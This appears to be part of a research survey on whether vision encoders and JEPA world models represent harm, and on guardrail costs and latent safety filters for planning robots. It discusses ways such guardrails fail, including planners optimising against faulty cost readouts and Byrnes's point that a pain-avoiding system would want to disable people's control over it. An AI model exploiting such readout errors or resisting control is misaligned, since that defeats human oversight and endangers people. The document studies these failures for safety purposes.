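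Other moral classifiers depend on language even more directly. *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction* (2022) describes a classifier trained on more than 21,000 written examples of moral and immoral behaviour. It works on photographs because CLIP places a picture and its description close together in the same space. The test images came from four sets, including SMID and a collection of real-life violence. *MoralCLIP* (2025) adds moral labels to the training itself, using 15,000 image-text pairs, on the view that existing vision-language models don't capture moral content well enough.

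None of these studies tests DINO, a masked autoencoder or a JEPA on moral content. No study in this section probes a JEPA for whether someone is being harmed, or for differences in intention when the movement is the same. The closest evidence comes from the friendly and hostile shapes in PHASE, which show that V-JEPA 2.1 represents something about social relations but do not show that it has a concept of harm.

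### Blood, weapons and scenery

A high score on SMID or on a collection of violent videos would still be hard to interpret. Harmful scenes often contain blood, weapons, crowds or dark streets, and vision encoders represent objects and scenery well. A probe could combine these cues and predict people's ratings without detecting that anyone is being harmed.

Suppose blood is visible in 90% of harmful pictures and 10% of harmless ones. A probe that detects only blood is right 90% of the time. On a new test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless pictures, and blood in half of each, the same probe is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

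Even without blood in the pictures, the probe could rely on weapons or facial expressions, so the test has to vary each likely cue independently of harm. Some cues can't be separated completely, since pain normally shows in a person's face or posture, and a good detector of harm should use that. The test should show whether the probe also works when the usual cues are misleading.

### An experiment with matched clips

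Surgery and stabbing make a useful pair because both involve a blade cutting into a body. An experimenter could film actors or render scenes to show each act in each setting.

| Act | Operating theatre | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A surgeon operates on a patient | A medic makes an emergency incision |
| Attack | Someone in surgical clothes stabs a patient | Someone stabs a passer-by |

Clips of treatments and attacks would have the same variation in amount of blood, type of blade, clothing and camera angle. People would rate every clip for harm, which would give a ceiling and identify unclear clips.

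The experimenter would first train a linear probe on the two common combinations, surgery in an operating theatre and stabbing in a street, and test it on the other two. A probe that had learned only the setting would get every test clip wrong, while one that had learned the act would get them right. Failure wouldn't prove that the encoder lacks a direction for harm, because both solutions fit the training clips equally well. The experimenter would therefore train next on all four combinations, so that the setting no longer predicts the label.

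A probe that separates surgery from stabbing might still rely on something specific to knives. To rule this out, the probe would also have to work, without further training, on different pairs, such as a play fight and an assault, or a lifeguard pulling a swimmer out of the water and an attacker holding one under. Conwell and colleagues' results on faces show why this test matters, since a probe that separates surgery from stabbing almost perfectly might score no better than chance on fights.

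Each pair should count as correct if the harmful clip gets the higher score, so that guessing gives 50%. This avoids the problem of a single threshold that affected Punzo and colleagues' minimal pairs. With 100 pairs, chance alone would produce scores between about 40% and 60%, so a study would need several hundred pairs to detect a small effect. Three comparisons would help to explain a success:

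- A probe on an untrained encoder would show how much depends on simple features such as colour.
- A probe on single frames would show whether motion is necessary.
- A regression on body joints, like Qin and Isik's, would show whether pose and distance are enough.

The same movement can carry different intentions. One rendered clip might begin with two children laughing and taking turns to push each other, and another with one child backing away from the other. Both would end with the same two-second push, with the faces hidden. The experimenter would give V-JEPA 2 the whole clip but fit the probe only to the vectors for those last two seconds. Because the encoder combines information across frames, these vectors could differ between the clips even though the pixels in those two seconds are identical. If a probe could tell them apart in new scenes, the encoder's representation of the push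 would depend on what came before it.

DINOv2 can serve as a control because it processes each frame separately and would produce identical vectors for the two pushes. Running V-JEPA 2 on the last two seconds alone should also reduce the probe's accuracy to chance. If it didn't, the clips would contain an unintended difference.

Even then, the probe might be detecting laughter or retreat earlier in the clip, which the encoder could have copied into the later vectors. Ruling this out would require test clips whose signs of play and hostility differ from those in the training clips. For example, the probe could be trained on clips with laughter and retreat, then tested on clips in which the children shake hands first or one steals the other's bag.

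Wrongness needs a different experiment because the facts that decide it may not be visible. A boxer and a mugger can land the same punch, but the boxer's is acceptable because both fighters agreed to the match before the video began. A vision encoder could learn from cues such as the ring and gloves that punches in a ring are usually acceptable, but the video might not show that a boxer had been forced to fight. Testing for wrongness would require telling the model about the agreement in speech or text, which a vision-only encoder cannot take as input.

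## Planners that score predicted representations: guardrails and safety filters

A reliable probe for harm could help a system choose safer plans as well as raise an alarm. Yann LeCun, who proposed the JEPA architecture, wants robots and AI assistants to predict the outcomes of many possible plans and penalise the dangerous ones. The penalties would depend on what a readout can recover from the predicted representations.

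### How an objective-driven system chooses an action

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the design. A perception module turns sensor data into a representation of the current situation, and a world model, preferably a JEPA, predicts how an action will change that representation. A cost module rates how bad each state is with a single number. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and never trained. The other, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so it can account for consequences beyond the last predicted state. An actor module searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. A memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

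LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave while at Meta, before he founded the company AMI Labs, splits the objectives in two. The task cost *T* measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. The guardrail cost *G* penalises unsafe states and applies to every step of the prediction. In the simplest version, the search solves

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\; T(\hat s_H)+\sum_{t=1}^{H} G(\hat s_t),\qquad \hat s_t = P(\hat s_{t-1},a_t)$$

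where *P* is the world model and $a_t$ the action at step *t*. The system carries out the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again.

Suppose a robot has to carry a hot pan to a table. The direct route reaches the table (*T* = 0) but passes close to a child (*G* = 5). A detour leaves the pan slightly short of the table when the prediction ends (*T* = 2, *G* = 0). The totals are 5 and 2, so the robot takes the detour. If *G* fails to detect the child, the totals are 0 and 2, and the robot takes the direct route.

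LeCun argues that such a system can be made safe because it acts only to minimise its objectives, so people can steer it by choosing them. The guardrails apply to every plan while the system runs, instead of shaping its behaviour through fine-tuning, and he says they can make it "safe by construction". He thinks language models lack this kind of control. If each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is 37% for *e* = 1% and *n* = 100. But this assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one.

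He expects to find the right objectives by trial and error in sandboxed systems, and compares the work to making laws.

### Byrnes's objection

A rule such as "do not injure people" has to be written as a function of a latent vector. The rule works only if "person" and "injury" can be read from that vector, both when it represents the present and when it represents a future that the world model has predicted.

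In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write this function. He is responding to LeCun's position paper behind the design, which suggests intrinsic costs for pain, hunger and the suffering of nearby people, and rewards for curiosity and human company. Byrnes objects that several of these would work against human control. For example, a system that avoids pain has a reason to take away people's ability to cause it.

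The paper doesn't specify how to compute the social costs, so Byrnes proposes a plausible method. People rate video frames on questions such as whether a human is in pain, a network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze it inside the cost module. The network then has to rate situations unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to estimate the costs of plans unlike any the system has tried. Both may make mistakes, and the search favours plans whose costs they underestimate. In one of his examples, the system edits films of happy people, adding odd textures that push the score far above that of any real scene.

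A readout that rarely misses a harmful plan can still fail often when a planner searches over many plans. Suppose a planner compares 300 plans and picks the quickest one that the readout marks as safe. Of these plans, 100 would hurt someone, and they are also the quickest. If the readout detects each harmful plan with 98% probability, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The planner then chooses a missed plan, so the robot hurts someone in 87% of such decisions.

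In practice, a readout that misses one plan will often miss similar ones, so its errors aren't independent. This correlation lowers the chance that the first batch contains any misses. But many planners search in rounds and draw new plans close to the best ones so far, so a single miss can fill the next batch with plans that the readout also misses.

Making the intrinsic cost immutable, as LeCun proposes, stops the system from rewriting its own rules, but it also preserves any errors in the readout. Byrnes calls the problem an open technical one and thinks that work on such systems should stop until someone solves it.

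### Does a vocabulary make a model easier to inspect?

The argument for language models is that they come with a list of named concepts. An inspector using the Jacobian lens can look for "knife" or "blackmail" without preparing a test for either. To find a concept in a JEPA, the inspector has to think of it first, collect examples and train a readout.

Being able to search for unexpected concepts is an advantage even if training a readout is routine, because labelled examples cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. Every safety filter described below uses labelled examples of failure. But having a vocabulary doesn't guarantee a reliable readout either. The probe on Gemma 3 4B, for example, missed most unfamiliar harmful requests.

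Another reply is that many costs are physical and can be specified without words. The position paper's examples include excessive force, extreme heat and low battery. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user uses a picture instead of words to specify what to avoid, and the filter treats any state whose latent is similar enough to the picture's as a failure. But the picture doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so a photograph of an injured person in a kitchen might cause the filter to avoid kitchens.

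Sensors can measure force or heat directly, but only in the present. A planner needs an estimate of future force, so it still has to read the force from a predicted latent. The two replies are convincing for collisions and temperature, which an experimenter can measure and label in large numbers. They are much weaker for injury, which no study has yet shown to be readable from a JEPA, and for consent, which may not be visible.

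### What LeWorldModel makes readable

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built one of the closest existing systems to LeCun's planner. Their model is the LeWM whose velocity probes failed in *Frozen in a Frame*. It has 15 million parameters and learns from recorded images and actions, using a prediction loss and the same Gaussian constraint as LeJEPA. To plan, it encodes the current image and an image of the goal, then looks for actions that minimise

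$$\lVert \hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2$$

LeWM's search starts with 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 that score best on the task, draws 300 new ones around them and repeats this up to 30 times. It has no guardrail. LeWM succeeded in 96% of trials at pushing a T-shaped block into place, compared with 92% for DINO-WM, which plans with frozen DINOv2 features.

Maes and colleagues also trained linear and MLP probes to predict physical variables. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values. The first three rows come from the block-pushing task, and the others from a simulated robot arm that moves a cube.

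| Variable | LeWM, linear | LeWM, MLP | DINO-WM, linear | DINO-WM, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher position | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| Block position | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Block angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Cube position | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Gripper position | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Gripper's horizontal angle | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.828 | 0.917 |
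| Joint velocity | 0.095 | 0.386 | 0.763 | 0.852 |
| Cube's horizontal angle | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.176 | 0.304 |

A linear probe can recover positions almost perfectly from LeWM's latent, but even an MLP can barely recover the arm's rotation and speed. If the gripper held a knife, a guardrail could read where the knife was but not which way it pointed. When Maes and colleagues decoded LeWM's predictions into images, the images kept the layout of the scene but gradually lost the gripper's angle as the prediction grew longer. Errors also accumulate from step to step, so planners have the same compounding problem that LeCun criticises in language models.

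A guardrail such as "stay 10 centimetres away" needs the actual distance. A high correlation isn't enough, because correlation doesn't measure errors of scale or offset. DINO-WM's linear probe for the pusher's position had a correlation of 0.977 but a mean squared error of 1.89, whereas always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

### Recognising failure and avoiding it

LeWM's probes measure physical variables. A latent safety filter instead learns what counts as a failure, checks each action that the robot is about to take, and replaces it with a safer one when necessary. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, compared several encoders for this purpose in four simulations:

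- a humanoid robot puts an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand;
- a car seen from above steers around two obstacles;
- a vehicle crosses an area with hazards, using its own camera;
- a car follows another without hitting it.

The classifiers that separate failures from other states are MLPs, trained on each encoder's output with the simulator's labels. An MLP can learn nonlinear boundaries, so the results don't show whether failure is linearly readable.

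Recognising a failure isn't enough to prevent one, since a car may be too fast to stop long before it touches the wall. The filter therefore learns a value *V* that combines the present safety margin *h* with the best outcome still available:

$$V(z)=\min\big\{h(z),\ \max_a V(f(z,a))\big\}$$

where *f* gives the next state. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall, so *h* = 10, but even full braking would leave it 2 metres past the wall's surface. Then *V* = −2, and the filter should have taken over earlier. For the apple task, *h* came from the learned classifier. Where the simulator supplied the distance to obstacles, Tabbara and colleagues used that instead.

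They tested filters on the first three tasks. The table shows how many steps per episode the robot spent in a failure state, first with a frozen encoder and then with one fine-tuned along with the filter. VC-1 is a masked autoencoder trained on robot and natural images, and R3M was trained partly on video descriptions.

| Encoder | Apple | Car from above | Hazard area |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, class token | 1.28 / 0.42 | 4.96 / 0.60 | 48.6 / 30.7 |
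| VC-1 | 4.76 / 1.74 | 8.92 / 7.26 | 53.5 / 19.4 |
| R3M | 1.88 / 0.44 | 8.44 / 7.90 | 73.4 / 48.5 |
| Trained with the world model | 3.82 / 8.10 | 4.66 / 4.50 | 48.3 / 35.7 |
| No filter | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.1 |

With frozen encoders, DINOv2's class token beat the masked autoencoder on all three tasks. The two were trained on different images, so the training objective may not be the reason. Some frozen encoders produced filters that did worse than no filter. Fine-tuning usually helped, but sometimes by making the robot too cautious to finish. In the hazard area, fine-tuning lowered the success rate with the DINOv2 filter from 44% to 26%, while the robot without a filter had a success rate of 100%.

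The version of DINOv2 that kept every patch vector was among the best at recognising failures on these tasks, but its filters never had the fewest violations when the value *V* alone triggered interventions. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that this version's very long vectors make *V* harder to learn.

### When the present is readable but the future isn't

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used linear probes and a real robot arm. They distinguished dangers the robot can't detect even in the present from dangers it can detect only once they have happened.

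In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A linear probe on the world model's encoding of ordinary camera images detected overheating with 87% accuracy. But most frames were safe, and accuracy was only 63% when safe and unsafe frames counted equally. With a thermal camera, it was 98%. The filter that used only the ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that used both cameras always lifted it.

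In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A linear probe on camera images recognised spills with 98.8% balanced accuracy. But in 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill in over half of the cases where the next movements caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake only once. The camera couldn't show whether the bottle was full, so no encoder could have extracted that information from the images. The probe's accuracy was a misleading measure for a guardrail, because a guardrail scores predicted states.

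Kim and colleagues then made the filter more cautious by lowering the predicted risk at which it intervened, until it allowed about 12% of spills. With the camera alone, the threshold had to fall to 2%, and the robot poured from an empty bottle in only 18% of trials. With touch, the threshold was 24%, and the robot poured in 60% of trials. Calibration can therefore compensate for a poor readout, but it makes the robot less useful.

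A filter can also improve when its model's probe scores don't. After Kim and colleagues trained the wax model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones, probes could detect overheating from its encoding no better than before. But the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although it often acted too early. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, but not how to estimate the wax's temperature.

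### An obstacle missing from the planner's latent

An encoder can lose information that is visible in the image. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested a JEPA planner that steers a ball through a maze with one movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The planner's latents for the two scenes were nearly identical, and a filter trained on them couldn't separate any of the pairs.

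The training loss probably explains this. It rewards the encoder for making the next latent predictable and for revealing which action the ball received, and both seldom require information about the block. LeWM's Gaussian constraint, which pushes the encoder to fill its available dimensions, might have preserved that information, but Mootz and colleagues didn't test it.

Mootz and colleagues compared using the safety labels in a classifier on the planner's latent, in the training of the world model, and in a small separate encoder. To measure how well each latent separates safe actions from unsafe ones, they grouped similar latents and actions into cells. If one cell holds ten safe actions and one unsafe action, and another holds five safe ones, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse ten of the fifteen safe actions to avoid the unsafe one. They call this share of safe actions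 the overlap.

| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Pairs separated | Block collisions accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the planner's latent | 96–97% | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model's training | 94–96% | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The separate encoder did far better, which confirms that the images contained the information. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of its episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate encoder.

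Mootz and colleagues set the thresholds of all three filters to guarantee that each would accept a new unsafe action with a probability of at most 2%, and each accepted about 2% of unsafe actions in tests. But the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of the unsafe actions caused by the block. Most unsafe actions involved the walls, so this weakness didn't show in the average. A guardrail for injuries could have the same problem if most of its test cases were collisions with furniture.

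The guarantee also covers only random actions like those in the recorded data, not the actions a planner selects. These filters check a single proposal after planning has finished, which gives them some protection because the planner doesn't optimise against them. But the planner also can't take the rule into account, so it may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. LeCun's guardrail avoids this problem by scoring every candidate plan, but the planner then optimises against it throughout the search.

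Moving to a separate safety encoder would be harder in LeCun's design, because an encoder needs an image and the predicted futures exist only as latents. The safety encoder would therefore need its own world model.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which a world model predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions. Its filter compares each prediction with the latent it later observes, and becomes more conservative when the two disagree. This can correct bad predictions, but it wouldn't reveal the missing block, because both latents would omit the block and so would agree until the ball hit it.

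### Harm that the robot causes

A guardrail also has to distinguish injuries that the robot causes from those it observes. If it penalised every view of an injured person, a rescue robot would stay away from accidents.

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, train world models to predict what an action changes. They save the full state of a simulator, run it once with the action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing, and train the model to predict the difference Δ*z* between the two latent futures. With a linear guardrail *w*·*z* + *b*, the harm due to the action would be

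$$(w\cdot z^{\text{act}}+b)-(w\cdot z^{\text{ref}}+b)=w\cdot\Delta z$$

The difference is zero if an injured person scores 0.9 whether or not the robot approaches, and 0.7 if a blow would raise someone's score from 0.1 to 0.8.

On an LeWM-style model trained from pixels, this method reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% relative to a model given the same data without the comparison. In a synthetic system with four objects and three irrelevant variables, a version with extra supervision identified the object that the action directly affected in 99.95% of cases. But the model received the objects in that system as separate variables, and the method does not distinguish a person from a box. The method also requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state.

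### Data without accidents, and encoders that change

Training a readout to detect failure requires examples of failure, which competent policies seldom produce. LeWM, for example, learned block pushing from 20,000 expert episodes. To get crashes for the driving task, Tabbara and colleagues added noise to the car's controller. Researchers can't deliberately injure people to collect examples of injuries, so those examples would have to come from simulations or actors, and the readout would have to transfer to real people.

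Goal-directed data can also weaken the representation itself, as when the Reacher arm's wrist angle became unreadable from consecutive frames. In other cases, such data can make a readout look better than it is. DINOv2 encodes one frame at a time, so it can't measure speed directly, yet a linear probe on DINO-WM predicted joint velocity with a correlation of 0.763. The reason may be that the scripted routine that collected the data usually moved the arm the same way from a given pose. If so, the same probe would give wrong speeds for a planner that moved the arm differently.

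Retraining the encoder can break a guardrail even when its readout works. Suppose the latent's first coordinate records how close a person is and its second how fast a tool is moving, and the guardrail reads the first with *w* = (1, 0). After more training, the encoder might store the same facts with the coordinates swapped. LeJEPA's theorem allows this because it fixes the latent only up to rotations and reflections. The unchanged guardrail would then penalise fast tools instead of nearby people. Tabbara and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when fine-tuning an encoder made the world model trained on its old outputs unusable.

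A guardrail with fixed weights therefore protects people only while the encoder is also frozen, but freezing the encoder would prevent the system from learning to perceive anything new. The alternative is to keep a fixed set of labelled examples and use it to refit and retest the readout after every change to the encoder. The guardrail would then be trainable, so its safety would depend on who controls the examples and the tests.
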